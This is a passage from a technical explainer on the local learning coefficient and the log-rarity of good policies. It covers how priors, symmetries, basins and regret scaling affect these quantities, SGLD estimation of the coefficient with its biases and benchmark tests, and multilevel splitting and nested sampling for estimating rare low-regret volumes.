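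The effect also depends on the optimum being at the centre of the prior. If the optimum is at a distance r from the centre, halving s multiplies the density there by 2^d exp(−3r²/(2s²)). A typical draw from the original prior lies at a distance of about s√d. If the optimum is that far out, halving s makes good policies rarer by about 0.81 nats per parameter. So the same change of prior can raise or lower log-rarity by a large amount without changing the LLC.

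Narrowing a centred prior reduces log-rarity less when some parameters don't affect the loss. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes a network in which each relevant parameter adds a quadratic term to the loss and the other parameters have no effect. Every value of those other parameters is already good enough, so narrowing the prior lowers log-rarity by only one bit per relevant parameter, or 2λ bits in total.

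### A case where the LLC tracks a finite tolerance

If the architecture, data and loss stay the same, the constants may vary little or vary together with λ. Urdshals and colleagues provide some evidence on this from Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. They rounded each model's weights to a grid and looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5.

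Their argument for a link with the LLC compares volumes. Rounding to a grid with spacing h moves the weights within a cell of volume about h^d. If this cell must be no larger than the low-loss region, h^d is at most V_B(ε). (This condition is rough, because a long, thin region can have a large volume and still not contain the cell.) Each weight then needs about −log2 V_B(ε)/d bits, which is the local counterpart of log-rarity divided by the number of parameters. Replacing V_B(ε) by ε^λ and dropping the constant gives (λ/d) log2(1/ε) bits per weight.

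For models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, the number of grid intervals needed rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC over a wide range of checkpoints (R² of at least 0.98). This is encouraging for using the LLC to rank checkpoints of one model. However, both quantities generally rise during training, so we would expect some correlation anyway. The fits also leave out some checkpoints, and the formula predicts that the logarithm of the number of intervals, not the number itself, is linear in the LLC.

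The formula without the constant can't explain the size of the effect, either. At a tolerance of 0.5, log2(1/ε) is 1, and λ/d is at most 1/2, so the formula gives at most half a bit per weight. Even the coarsest grid in the experiment uses two bits by the researchers' count. If the volume argument is right, most of the bits come from the constant, and the correlation suggests that the constant and the estimated LLC rose together during training. They may not rise together across different architectures or tasks.

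### Copies of the same policy

An LLC measurement covers one neighbourhood in parameter space, but log-rarity depends on every parameter setting that is good enough. In a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, no two of which have the same weights, swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. The units can be ordered in 100! ways, so the same policy appears at 100! separate points in parameter space.

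If the prior draws each unit's weights independently from the same distribution, all these copies have the same low-loss volume. For tolerances small enough that the regions around them don't overlap,

V(ε) = 100! × V_B(ε),

provided that no other basin contributes. The copies therefore lower log-rarity by log 100! = 364 nats, or 525 bits. They leave λ unchanged, because multiplying a volume by a constant doesn't affect its exponent. If the units use the tanh function, reversing the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights also preserves the output. This multiplies the number of copies by 2^100 and takes off another 69 nats.

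The correction cancels when both networks have the same hidden width. It doesn't cancel between widths of 100 and 50, because log 50! is only 148 nats. Counting the copies would favour the wider network by 215 nats, enough to reverse many comparisons between small networks.

A continuous symmetry instead produces a valley of equally good parameters, and a small ball contains only part of it. For the loss w1² on the square [−1, 1]², a box that extends 0.1 from the origin along the free w2-axis contains a tenth of the low-loss volume, which adds 2.3 nats to −log V_B(ε). With a thousand free directions, a box that extends 0.1 along each would add 2,300 nats. The box and the whole square have the same exponent, so the size of the neighbourhood matters far more for the volume than for the LLC.

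### Basins with different exponents

Suppose now that the volumes 10^−6 ε and ε³ belong to two basins of one architecture, with equally good optima. The total volume is

V(ε) = 10^−6 ε + ε³.

The global coefficient is 1, the smaller of the two exponents. At ε = 10^−2, however, the basin with exponent 1 holds only 1% of the volume. An LLC measured in that basin would equal the global coefficient but describe almost none of the policies that a random draw finds at that tolerance.

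The slope of the log-rarity curve takes this into account. Differentiating log V with respect to log ε gives the average of the basins' exponents, weighted by their shares of the volume:

slope = Σ λ_k V_k(ε) / Σ V_k(ε).

This is 2.98 at ε = 10^−2, 2 at 10^−3 and 1.02 at 10^−4. Here a trained policy may be in either basin, and we can't tell from its LLC how much of the volume its basin holds.

### The scale of the regret

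Log-rarity depends only on how policies rank, but the LLC also depends on how fast the regret rises near the optimum. Let G be the regret, and replace it by G^k for some positive k, which leaves every policy's rank unchanged. The condition G^k ≤ ε is the same as G ≤ ε^(1/k), so when m = 1 the new volume law is

V(ε^(1/k)) ≈ c ε^(λ/k).

Raising G to the power k changes the exponent from λ to λ/k. The zeta function gives the same result, because ζ(z) becomes ζ(kz) and its largest pole moves from −λ to −λ/k.

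As a check, let λ = 2 and c = 1, and take a policy with a regret of 0.01. Its log-rarity is 2 log 100 ≈ 9.2 nats. Squaring the regret gives 0.0001 and reduces the exponent λ to 1, so the log-rarity is log 10,000, which is also about 9.2 nats.

Such changes of scale are common. Mean squared error and its square root rank models in the same order, but the exponent is twice as large for the square root. Suppose one team reports a coefficient of 2 based on mean squared error, and another reports 3 based on its square root. The second looks larger, but it is 1.5 when converted to mean squared error.

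Changing the units of regret is less harmful. Multiplying the regret by a positive number a doesn't change the exponent, but it changes the constant from c to c a^(−λ). A policy's own log-rarity stays the same if its tolerance is converted too. If ε stays at 0.01 when the units change from points to hundredths of a point, R(ε) rises by λ log 100, or 13.8 nats for λ = 3. More generally, an increasing rescaling preserves the LLC if it keeps zero regret at zero and has a finite positive slope at zero.

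In Bayesian learning the log-likelihood fixes the scale, because the posterior multiplies the prior by the exponential of minus the loss. Regret has no built-in scale, so Elliott and colleagues adopt a principle from control theory that makes probability proportional to e^(−cost), with regret as the cost. This choice is reasonable, but weighting policies by e^(−cost²) would rank them the same way and halve their LLCs.

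### From log-rarity to the LLC

A single value of log-rarity can't determine λ, because any positive exponent can produce that value with a suitable constant factor. For example, at ε = 10^−3, the volumes 10^−6 ε and ε³ both give 29.9 bits, although their exponents are 1 and 3.

Two readings are enough if both tolerances lie in the power-law range and m = 1. Subtracting one from the other removes the constant:

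λ ≈ [R(aε) − R(ε)] / log(1/a), with 0 < a < 1.

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) defines the LLC as the limit of this expression as ε goes to zero, with the volume confined to a ball. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) uses the version with a = 1/2, which goes back to Watanabe. In the table above, A's log-rarity rises by 3.3 bits, from 33.2 to 36.5, as the tolerance falls from 10^−4 to 10^−5. Dividing 3.3 by log2 10 gives 1, as expected.

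Spacing the two tolerances further apart reduces the effect of reading errors on the estimate of λ, but makes it more likely that one of the readings is outside the power-law range. Suppose each reading has an independent error of 0.1 nats, or about 10% in the volume. The error in λ is then 0.1 × √2/log(1/a), which is 0.20 if the tolerances differ by a factor of 2 and 0.03 if they differ by a factor of 100.

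A multiplicity above 1 biases the result downwards, as it did for the loss w1²w2² in the previous section. A third reading can show that the slope is still changing, but a constant slope doesn't prove that it has reached its limit. With the two basins above, readings between 0.1 and 0.01 lie almost exactly on a line with slope 3, while the limiting slope is 1.

Measurements of R over the whole space also estimate the global coefficient, not the LLC of a particular policy. Finding the LLC at w* requires restricting both volumes to a ball around w* that contains no points with the same regret that are more degenerate than w*. Copies of w* elsewhere in the space don't affect the global estimate, because the factor of 100! cancels in the subtraction.

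The two quantities are most useful together. In the power-law range with m = 1, one reading of log-rarity and the global coefficient determine the log-rarity at every smaller tolerance:

R(ε′) ≈ R(ε) + λ log(ε/ε′).

Extrapolating from A's reading of 36.5 bits at a tolerance of 10^−5, with an exponent of 1, gives 46.5 bits at 10^−8. In a large network, this extrapolation requires a very accurate estimate of λ. If λ is 500,000 with an error of 1%, each factor of ten in the tolerance adds an error of about 11,500 nats to the extrapolated log-rarity.

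## Estimating the learning coefficient with Langevin sampling

Two measurements of log-rarity give an estimate of λ, but the low-loss region around a trained network is usually far too small to measure with random draws. Researchers instead sample parameters near the chosen minimum and measure how much the loss rises on average.

### From an average loss to λ

Let K(w) be the excess loss, or the excess regret for a policy. The *tempered posterior* is the prior reweighted by exp(−b K(w)), where b is the *inverse temperature*. At b = 0 this posterior equals the prior, and as b grows it concentrates on parameters with low loss.

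Suppose the volume law holds with m = 1, so that V(ε) = c ε^λ. The prior probability of an excess loss between ε and ε + dε is then cλ ε^(λ−1) dε, and the reweighting multiplies it by e^(−bε). For large b, the total weight is

Z(b) = ∫ cλ ε^(λ−1) e^(−bε) dε = c Γ(λ + 1) b^(−λ),

where Γ is the gamma function. The average excess loss is −d(log Z)/db, which gives

average excess loss = λ/b, or λ = b × average excess loss.

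The volume constant c disappears because it adds the same amount to log Z at every b. This makes λ easy to estimate, but the estimate contains no information about c, which is needed to compute log-rarity.

Under the tempered posterior, the excess loss follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/b and variance λ/b². So N independent samples determine λ with a relative error of about 1/√(λN). If λ is 100, then 100 independent samples give an error of about 1%, however rare such parameters are under the prior. The difficulty is obtaining nearly independent samples.

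### The slope at one tolerance

When V(ε) isn't an exact power law, b times the average excess loss still has a simple meaning. Let s(ε) be the slope of log V against log ε. Integration by parts gives

b × average excess loss = average of s(ε), with weights proportional to e^(−bε) V(ε).

The weights peak where s(ε) = bε, near ε = λ/b. The estimate is therefore the slope of the log-rarity curve, averaged over tolerances around that point.

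For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.001w² from the previous section has a true λ of 1/2, but the slope is close to 1/4 at all but the smallest tolerances.

| Inverse temperature b | Estimate | Tolerance near which it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 10² | 0.25 | 2.5 × 10^−3 |
| 10⁶ | 0.37 | 4 × 10^−7 |
| 10⁸ | 0.49 | 5 × 10^−9 |

Even with a perfect sampler, each row is correct only for its own tolerance. To find the slope at a tolerance that matters in practice, one has to choose b so that the average excess loss equals that tolerance. For a policy with λ = 1,000 and a tolerated regret of 10 points, b should be about 100. The standard choice of b depends only on the number of training examples, so it generally gives the slope at a different tolerance.

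### The practical estimator

Lau and colleagues turned this calculation into a method for neural networks. They use the training loss L_n, the average loss over n examples, because the expected loss is unknown. They set b = n/log n. With b = n, the typical excess loss would be about λ/n, and the sampling error in L_n would remain a fixed fraction of it as n grows. Dividing b by log n raises the typical excess loss enough to make that fraction shrink.

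The variance of the ideal estimate shrinks slowly as the number of examples, n, grows. A theorem by Watanabe, restated for the local case in *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025), bounds this variance by about λ/(2 log n) if the model can represent the true distribution. For n = 10⁶ and λ = 100, the standard deviation is at most about 1.9. Halving the bound on the variance would take 10¹² examples.

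To keep the sampler near the minimum w*, Lau and colleagues replace the prior with a Gaussian centred there. The sampling density is then proportional to

exp( −b L_n(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² ),

where γ is the *localisation strength*. The Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1/√γ in every direction, so a larger γ pulls the samples closer to w*.

They sample from this density with *stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), a method that Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. It resembles ordinary training with noise added to every step:

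1. Start at w*.
2. Draw a minibatch, a small random part of the training data. Compute its loss and gradient at the current parameters, and record the loss.
3. Update the parameters by

   w ← w − (η/2) [ b × minibatch gradient + γ (w − w*) ] + √η ξ,

   where η is the step size and ξ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. Discard the early part of the run, known as the *burn-in*, and average the remaining losses.
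6. Subtract L_n(w*) and multiply by b.

The gradient term moves the parameters towards lower loss, while the noise spreads them out. For small steps and exact gradients, these effects balance when the parameters are distributed according to the density above.

Burn-in is necessary because the run starts at the minimum, where the excess loss is zero, so including the early losses would make the estimate too low. Lau and colleagues recommend waiting until the recorded loss stops rising, since even a slow upward drift can indicate a serious underestimate.

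A minibatch loss is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the full training loss, and computing the gradient already produces it, so each sample takes about as much computation as one ordinary training step. But the final multiplication by b magnifies any error in the average loss or in L_n(w*). With n = 10⁶, b is about 72,000, so an error of 0.001 in either loss shifts the estimated learning coefficient by about 72.

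### How the pull biases the estimate

The Gaussian pull reduces the estimate when the loss is nearly flat in some directions. Suppose the excess loss is ½ Σ hᵢ xᵢ², where xᵢ is the distance from w* along axis i and hᵢ is the curvature. The sampling density is then Gaussian, with variance 1/(bhᵢ + γ) along axis i. Averaging the loss and multiplying by b gives

estimate = ½ Σ bhᵢ/(bhᵢ + γ).

With four parameters and every curvature positive, λ = 4/2 = 2. Take b = 1000 and γ = 100:

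| Curvature h | bh | Contribution to the estimate | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.455 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 1.20 | 2 |

A direction counts almost fully toward the estimate if its curvature is well above γ/b (0.1 here), and hardly at all if its curvature is well below that. Lowering γ to 1 raises the estimate to 1.74.

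By the identity above, 1.20 is still the correct average slope of the log-rarity curve under a Gaussian prior of width 1/√γ centred at w*. But the log-rarity of the original policy is defined using a different prior.

The pull also makes the estimate depend on the choice of coordinates, although the LLC does not. Measuring the flattest parameter in units 100 times larger changes its curvature from 0.001 to 10. With the same γ, the estimate rises from 1.20 to 1.69, while λ stays at 2. Lau and colleagues tested the estimator by applying the ReLU rescaling described earlier to two adjacent layers of a network. Their estimates stayed constant, up to statistical error, over eight orders of magnitude of scaling, but they had to adjust the step size of each group of weights by hand to match.

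A weak pull causes the opposite problem, because the sampler may drift to a more degenerate minimum. For the loss w1²w2⁴, the LLC is 1/2 at (0, 0.5) but 1/4 at the origin. The Gaussian density at the origin is positive for any γ, so if γ stays fixed while b grows, the region around the origin eventually dominates and the estimate tends to 1/4. With γ = 100, this happens only when b reaches about 10²¹. With γ = 10, the origin is only 1.6 standard deviations from w*, and the sampler reaches it easily.

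Lau and colleagues conjecture that the Gaussian version recovers the LLC under suitable conditions on γ, but they leave the conditions and the proof to future work. The example shows that the Gaussian version does not always recover the LLC when γ is fixed.

### Step size and length of run

Steps that are too large make the estimate too high. On a quadratic loss without the pull, if each update shrinks the distance from w* in some direction by a fraction a before adding noise, that direction contributes 1/(2 − a) instead of 1/2. The error is 5% at a = 0.1, and the run diverges as a approaches 2. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, simulated this on the loss u² and got 0.528, compared with 0.526 from the formula at the same step size.

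The steepest direction limits the step size, and the flattest direction determines how long the run has to be. In the four-parameter example, a step size of 2 × 10^−5 gives a = 0.1 in the steepest direction. It then takes about 1,000 steps for the sampler's position in the flattest direction to stop depending on where it started, compared with about 100,000 without the pull. A stronger pull therefore makes sampling faster but increases the bias.

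Minibatch gradients add noise beyond what the sampler adds deliberately. If the gradients of individual examples have variance σ² in some direction and each minibatch contains B examples, the extra variance per step is ηb²σ²/(4B) times the variance of the deliberate noise. This is about 5% when η = 2 × 10^−8, b = 72,000, B = 500 and σ² = 1. Reducing η shrinks this error but slows the sampler.

To tune the step size, Lau and colleagues use the *Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm* (MALA), which corrects step-size errors by rejecting some proposed steps. They keep every SGLD step but calculate the probability that MALA would have accepted it, and they aim for an average of 90–95%. (Their appendix reverses the advice for values outside this range. A low acceptance rate calls for a smaller step, not a larger one.)

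### Tests against exact values

The main test of accuracy uses *deep linear networks*, whose learning coefficients can be calculated exactly with a formula Miki Aoyagi published in 2024. These networks multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear step between them. They therefore compute the same functions as a single matrix, but many combinations of weights give the same product.

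For example, suppose the input, output and every hidden layer have 10 units, and the correct matrix has rank 5. Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 50 for one layer, 47 for two and 46 for three, although the number of weights rises from 100 to 200 to 300. An estimator that only counted parameters would fail badly on these networks.

Lau and colleagues compared SGLD estimates with these exact values, as did Furman and Lau (2024) in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. They generated random networks in six size classes, from about a thousand parameters to 100 million. The largest had up to 40 hidden layers of up to 3,000 units each. They drew the weights from a Gaussian, reduced the rank of about half the matrices, and used each network to label 10⁵ or 10⁶ random inputs. They then ran SGLD for 10,000 to 50,000 steps with γ = 1 and kept the last 10% of each run.

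The estimates closely followed the exact values for 545 networks across all six classes. They remained accurate when Lau and colleagues started from a minimum found by ordinary training instead of from the weights that generated the data. This matters because a trained network's minimum depends on the same data that the estimator uses.

This is strong evidence, but only for one kind of network and one range of settings. With γ = 1 and n = 10⁶, γ/b is about 10⁻⁵, so the pull suppresses only extremely flat directions. The test provides little evidence about estimates with γ = 100 and fewer data points. Lau and colleagues also based much of their tuning advice on deep linear networks, where they knew the correct answers. Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, while the estimate is for one randomly chosen global minimum. Lau and colleagues expect the two to be close but have no proof.

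In a second test, Furman and Lau compared SGLD with MALA, which computes gradients on the full dataset. They used a ReLU network with 10 inputs, 10 outputs and two hidden layers of 20 units, and varied the dataset from 100 to 100,000 examples. The two samplers gave nearly identical estimates at every size, and SGLD was much faster on large datasets. The agreement indicates that using minibatches had little effect on the estimates in this network. The comparison doesn't test the effect of the pull, which would bias both samplers in the same way.

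### Which sampler works best

Hitchcock and Hoogland used deep linear networks to compare five samplers: plain SGLD, two versions with adaptive step sizes, and two that add momentum. They generated 100 problems in each of four size classes, from 100,000 to 100 million parameters, and ran each sampler for 50,000 steps at a range of step sizes.

Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but for plain SGLD many runs diverged at those step sizes. The two adaptive versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and their estimates varied less, although the advantage was less clear in the smallest class.

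Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend the version based on *RMSProp*, a training method that divides each parameter's step by the recent root-mean-square size of its gradient. It therefore takes smaller steps in steep directions and larger steps in flat ones, which reduces the conflict between step size and length of run. The other adaptive version, based on the Adam optimiser, was about as accurate, but its errors grew gradually as the step size increased. RMSProp failed abruptly, with estimates far above the theoretical maximum of d/2, so a bad step size is easy to recognise even when the exact LLC is unknown.

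They also measured how often each sampler ranked two networks correctly by LLC. The adaptive versions again did better, and they ranked networks well even at step sizes too small to estimate the LLC accurately. This is encouraging for comparing networks, but the networks in each class differed widely in depth and width, so ranking two checkpoints of one network may be harder.

### Reducing noise and avoiding the baseline

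The standard estimator needs L_n(w*) as a baseline. Watanabe proposed removing it by measuring the average loss at two inverse temperatures, b1 and b2. The averages differ by λ(1/b1 − 1/b2), so the baseline cancels. Imai's method instead multiplies the variance of the loss, which is λ/b², by b² to get λ. It needs no baseline because adding a constant to the loss doesn't change the variance.

Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, proposed a different baseline. They average the model's predictions over the ordinary posterior, with b = n, and compute the training loss of the averaged prediction. They subtract this from the average loss at b = n/log n. For data from a single Poisson distribution and a mixture of two Poisson distributions as the model, λ is exactly 0.75. With 750 observations, they obtained:

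| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two temperatures, b = 1 and 1.5 times n/log n | 0.777 | 0.23 |
| Two temperatures, b = 1 and 5 times n/log n | 0.773 | 0.09 |
| Variance of the loss | 0.754 | 0.13 |
| Takio and Suzuki | 0.758 | 0.07 |

The new baseline gave the smallest spread, with almost as little bias as the variance method. But the model has only three parameters, and Takio and Suzuki did not test neural networks. Their baseline also requires predicted probabilities for individual observations, which a policy's regret does not provide.

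Minibatches also cause a problem for the variance method, because random error in the recorded losses averages out of the mean but adds to the variance, and the factor b² magnifies it. Cai corrects for this by evaluating the loss on several independent minibatches at the same parameters, measuring the noise from the spread of the results, and subtracting it.

In a test on the loss u², with b = 10⁴ and 64 noisy evaluations per sample, the noise added 6.25 to an estimate that should have been close to 0.5. The uncorrected method gave 6.83 and the corrected one gave 0.58. Most of the remaining difference came from the step size, which alone would raise the value to 0.55. For the loss u²v², which has λ = 1/2 and m = 2, the corrected estimate was 0.43, close to the exact value of 0.42 at this temperature. The shortfall from 1/2 therefore came from the logarithm in the volume law, not from the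 correction.

The correction can reverse a trend. Cai trained five small networks on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Between epochs 40 and 100, the average uncorrected estimate fell from 801 to 559, while the corrected one rose from 180 to 228. Both trends held in all five networks. At epoch 40, noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected value.

Cai does not present the corrected values as LLCs, because a network may not be at a minimum in the middle of training. If the loss has gradient g at the starting point and no curvature, the standard estimator gives −b²‖g‖²/γ and the variance method gives +b²‖g‖²/γ. With b = 1000, γ = 100 and a gradient of length 0.1, these are −100 and +100. After one epoch, the networks averaged −3,161 with the standard estimator and +1,385 with the corrected variance method. These can't both be LLCs, because LLCs are always positive.

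### Why most estimates serve only for comparison

For most neural networks, the exact LLC is not known, so estimates can't be checked against it. Lau and colleagues therefore compare estimates only between networks that share a context, using the same sampler settings. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset while varying the learning rate, batch size or momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum were associated with lower estimates and better test accuracy.

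The sampler settings may explain why the absolute values are hard to interpret. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so n/log n is about 4,600. With that value and the paper's step size, the sampler needs roughly 2,000 steps to settle in a direction of curvature 1, and roughly 20,000 in a direction of curvature 0.1. The runs had 2,500 or 3,000 steps, so they probably captured the steep directions and missed much of the contribution from flatter ones.

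Estimates made with the same b and γ can have different biases, even with a perfect sampler. The four-parameter minimum above has λ = 2 but an estimate of 1.20. A minimum with three directions of curvature 10, and a fourth along which the loss is constant, has λ = 1.5 and an estimate of 1.49. The estimates therefore rank these two minima in the wrong order.

Repeating the sampling does not reveal this kind of error. Lau and colleagues trained a network with 1.9 million parameters on MNIST 80 times with each of two optimisers. The estimates were all around 1,000 and varied little from run to run. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but it does not rule out a bias common to every run. Varying γ, b and the length of the sampling run is a better check, because an accurate estimate should hardly change.

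### What the theory leaves open

Watanabe's theorem assumes exact samples from a bounded neighbourhood of w*, but the Gaussian pull has no boundary and SGLD samples are only approximate. Furman and Lau point out that replacing full gradients with minibatch gradients loses the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling.

Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the standard convergence theorems for SGLD do not apply to deep linear networks with two or more layers. Those theorems require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with distance. With M layers, the squared error is a polynomial of degree 2M in the weights, so its gradient can grow as distance to the power 2M − 1. Earlier work showed that Langevin sampling with a fixed step size diverges in the long run when the gradient grows faster than linearly.

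For example, this can happen with the loss w⁴. With b = 1000 and η = 10^−5, an update without noise or pull multiplies w by 1 − 0.02w². Starting from w = 20, the next two points are −140 and about 55,000. But typical samples have |w| near 0.1, and the sampler becomes unstable only beyond |w| = 10. Under the target density, a value that large has a probability of roughly e^(−10,000,000), so a run of practical length would almost never reach one.

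This may partly explain why SGLD works locally without a global guarantee. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard a full explanation as an open problem. In particular, nobody has determined how far from w* a finite run effectively explores, and so which neighbourhood the estimated LLC describes.

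## Estimating log-rarity by passing through rising thresholds

Langevin sampling near a minimum gives the exponent of the volume law but not the constant c, so it can't give a policy's log-rarity. *Multilevel splitting* estimates the volume itself over the whole parameter space. Kahn and Harris introduced the method in the early 1950s to study particle transmission.

### The procedure

Every policy that meets a strict tolerance also meets a looser one. For tolerances ε1 > ε2 > … > εK, the low-loss volume is therefore

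V(εK) = V(ε1) × [V(ε2)/V(ε1)] × … × [V(εK)/V(εK−1)].

Each ratio is the share of the policies meeting one tolerance that also meet the next. In terms of return, the thresholds rise as the tolerances fall. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw N policies, called *particles*, from the prior and measure their returns.
2. Set a threshold that a fixed share of them pass, such as the best tenth. If it would overshoot the target, use the target instead.
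3. Record the share that passed and discard the other policies.
4. Copy randomly chosen survivors until there are N policies again.
5. Move each copy many times with a Markov chain, a sequence of random steps that each depend only on the current position. The chain must preserve the prior and never fall below the threshold.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the threshold reaches the target.
7. Multiply the recorded shares to estimate V, or add their negative logarithms to estimate R.

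The moves in step 5 turn the copies into different policies. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, build a suitable chain from any reversible chain that preserves the prior. If a proposed step would fall below the threshold, the policy stays where it is. For a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation s, one can propose

w′ = √(1 − β²) w + β s ξ,

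where ξ is standard Gaussian noise as before and β, between 0 and 1, sets the step size. The variance of w′ is (1 − β²)s² + β²s² = s², so the proposal preserves the prior and only the return needs checking. Unlike SGLD, this requires no gradient.

In the earlier problem with 20 states and four actions, a move could redraw the action in one state. Suppose the threshold rises by one right action at a time, with 1,000 policies at each of the 20 stages. The last stage is the hardest, because only one in 61 policies with at least 19 right actions is perfect. If the policies at each stage are independent, a stage with N policies and passing share p adds (1 − p)/(Np) to the variance of the estimated log-rarity. The estimate then has a standard deviation of 0.39 nats, or 0.57 bits, around the true value of 40 bits. Plain sampling would need about 7 × 10¹² draws for the same precision.

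### How many policies to keep

For a given number of thresholds, the error is smallest when every threshold has the same passing share. Setting such thresholds in advance requires knowing how returns are distributed, so the adaptive version in step 2 sets them from the current policies' returns. Cérou and Guyader prove that for large N, the adaptive version is as precise as one with fixed thresholds in the best positions.

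A threshold that a share ρ of the policies pass adds log(1/ρ) nats to the log-rarity. It therefore takes R/log(1/ρ) thresholds to reach R, and the variance formula gives the total error. For R = 300 nats and N = 1,000, with independent policies at every threshold, the results are:

| Policies kept each time | Thresholds | New policies drawn | Standard deviation of R, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 130 | 117,000 | 1.08 |
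| 50% | 433 | 216,000 | 0.66 |
| 75% | 1,043 | 261,000 | 0.59 |
| All but the worst | about 300,000 | 300,000 | 0.55 |

Keeping more policies at each threshold reduces the error but requires sampling more new ones. The last row is essentially *nested sampling*, which John Skilling published in 2006. It keeps N points and repeatedly replaces the worst one with a draw from the prior restricted to points that score higher. Each replacement multiplies the remaining prior volume by about e^(−1/N).

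Skilling wanted to compute the average likelihood of a statistical model under its prior. Birge, Chang and Polson (2012), in *Split Sampling*, write that average as an integral of the likelihood over the remaining prior volume and class both nested sampling and splitting as product estimators. If return replaces likelihood, the same sequence of removals traces the log-rarity curve.

### The error in the ideal case

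The last row of the table follows from how log-rarity is distributed across random policies. A policy's log-rarity is −log V evaluated at its regret. If returns vary continuously, a random policy's log-rarity exceeds x nats with probability e^(−x), so log-rarity has an exponential distribution with mean 1 in any environment.

The smallest of N such values has an exponential distribution with mean 1/N. After the worst policy is removed, the amounts by which the other values exceed its value are again exponential with mean 1, because the exponential distribution is memoryless. The replacement's excess has the same distribution, so each removal raises the threshold by an independent exponential step with mean 1/N.

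The number of removals J needed to reach a log-rarity of R then has a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent events, with mean NR. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the estimate J/N has mean R and

variance of the estimated log-rarity = R/N.

For a log-rarity of 300 nats and 1,000 particles, the standard deviation is √0.3 ≈ 0.55 nats. A typical error therefore changes the estimated volume by a factor of about 1.7, which is small when the probability is e^(−300).

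*Simulation and estimation of extreme quantiles and extreme probabilities* (Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber, 2011) introduced the Poisson analysis, which gives the exact distribution of the estimates. *Moving Particles* (2014) adds that in the ideal case, K separate runs with N particles each are as precise as one run with KN particles, so the work can run in parallel.

Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, prove that the estimate of V is unbiased however many particles each round removes. They also find that, for large N, removing one per round gives the lowest variance and takes the least computation. Not counting sorting time, estimating V with a relative error of δ takes about (R² + R)/δ² draws. For R = 27.7 nats and a 10% error, that is about 80,000 draws, compared with 1.1 × 10¹⁴ for plain sampling.

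These results assume that the score is continuous and that one can draw independent policies exactly from the prior restricted to scores above any threshold. Bréhier and colleagues call the second assumption a severe limitation in practice. R/N is therefore best read as the error of a perfect sampler.

### Slow mixing

A Markov chain only approximates independent draws. If the copies move too little between thresholds, they stay close to their ancestors, and after several rounds most policies may descend from a few early survivors. Bréhier and colleagues note that the resulting bias and correlations disappear as the number of moves grows, but the number required can be very large.

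For example, suppose the low-regret region is a ball of radius r in d dimensions with nearly uniform prior density. Almost all its volume lies within a distance of about r/d of the surface. A random step of length ℓ moves a point outwards by about ℓ²/(2r) on average, so steps much longer than r/√d usually leave the ball. A random walk with steps of length r/√d needs about d moves to travel a distance r.

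With a million parameters, each policy would therefore need about a million moves per threshold. Reaching 300 nats with 1,000 policies, 10% of which pass each threshold, would take about 10¹¹ policy evaluations, and each evaluation may require many episodes. Chains that use gradients could move further per step, but only if the gradient of the return is available.

### Separate regions

More moves don't help if the low-regret region splits into parts that the chain can't cross between. The particles then have to land in the right part before it separates from the others. Take the two basins discussed earlier, with volumes of 10⁻⁶ ε and ε³, and suppose they separate at ε = 0.1. At that threshold, the basin with exponent 1 holds only one ten-thousandth of the volume, but at ε = 10⁻⁵ it holds nearly all the volume.

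With 1,000 particles, the probability that none is in this basin when it separates is about 90%. A run with no particles there follows the other basin and gives a log-rarity of 49.8 bits at ε = 10⁻⁵ instead of the correct 36.5. Repeating the run would probably give the same wrong answer several times. In most of the remaining runs, exactly one particle is in this basin, which makes the basin's estimated share ten times too large and the log-rarity 3.3 bits too low.

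Lagnoux and Lezaud (2018), in *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities*, analyse a similar problem for random trajectories. They split the variance into the usual counting error and a term that arises whenever points on the same threshold have different chances of reaching the target. Applying the same reasoning to the two basins gives a relative variance in V of about 10 with 1,000 particles, compared with about 0.02 from the ideal formula.

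Using more particles in a single run helps here, although in the ideal case splitting them among many small runs would work equally well. Birge and colleagues also describe *diffuse nested sampling*, a variant by Brewer and colleagues that lets points fall back to lower thresholds. A policy can then leave a poor basin, cross the region where the basins are still connected, and climb again elsewhere.

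### Plateaus of equal return

Many policies can have exactly the same return, which violates the assumption of a continuous score. In the 20-state problem, only 7.7% of the policies with at least 16 right actions have more than 16. A threshold set to the return of the lowest-scoring policy in the best tenth therefore stays at 16, and the run never finishes.

Removing one policy at a time causes a different error. Suppose each removal multiplies the estimated volume by 1 − 1/N, and each replacement must have a strictly higher return. If a share f of the policies are on the lowest plateau, removing them one at a time multiplies the estimate by about e^(−f), but the correct factor is 1 − f. At the last plateau before a perfect policy, f = 60/61, so the estimate is multiplied by 0.37 when it should be multiplied by 0.016. Over the whole 20-state problem, the method would give about 17 bits instead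 of 40.

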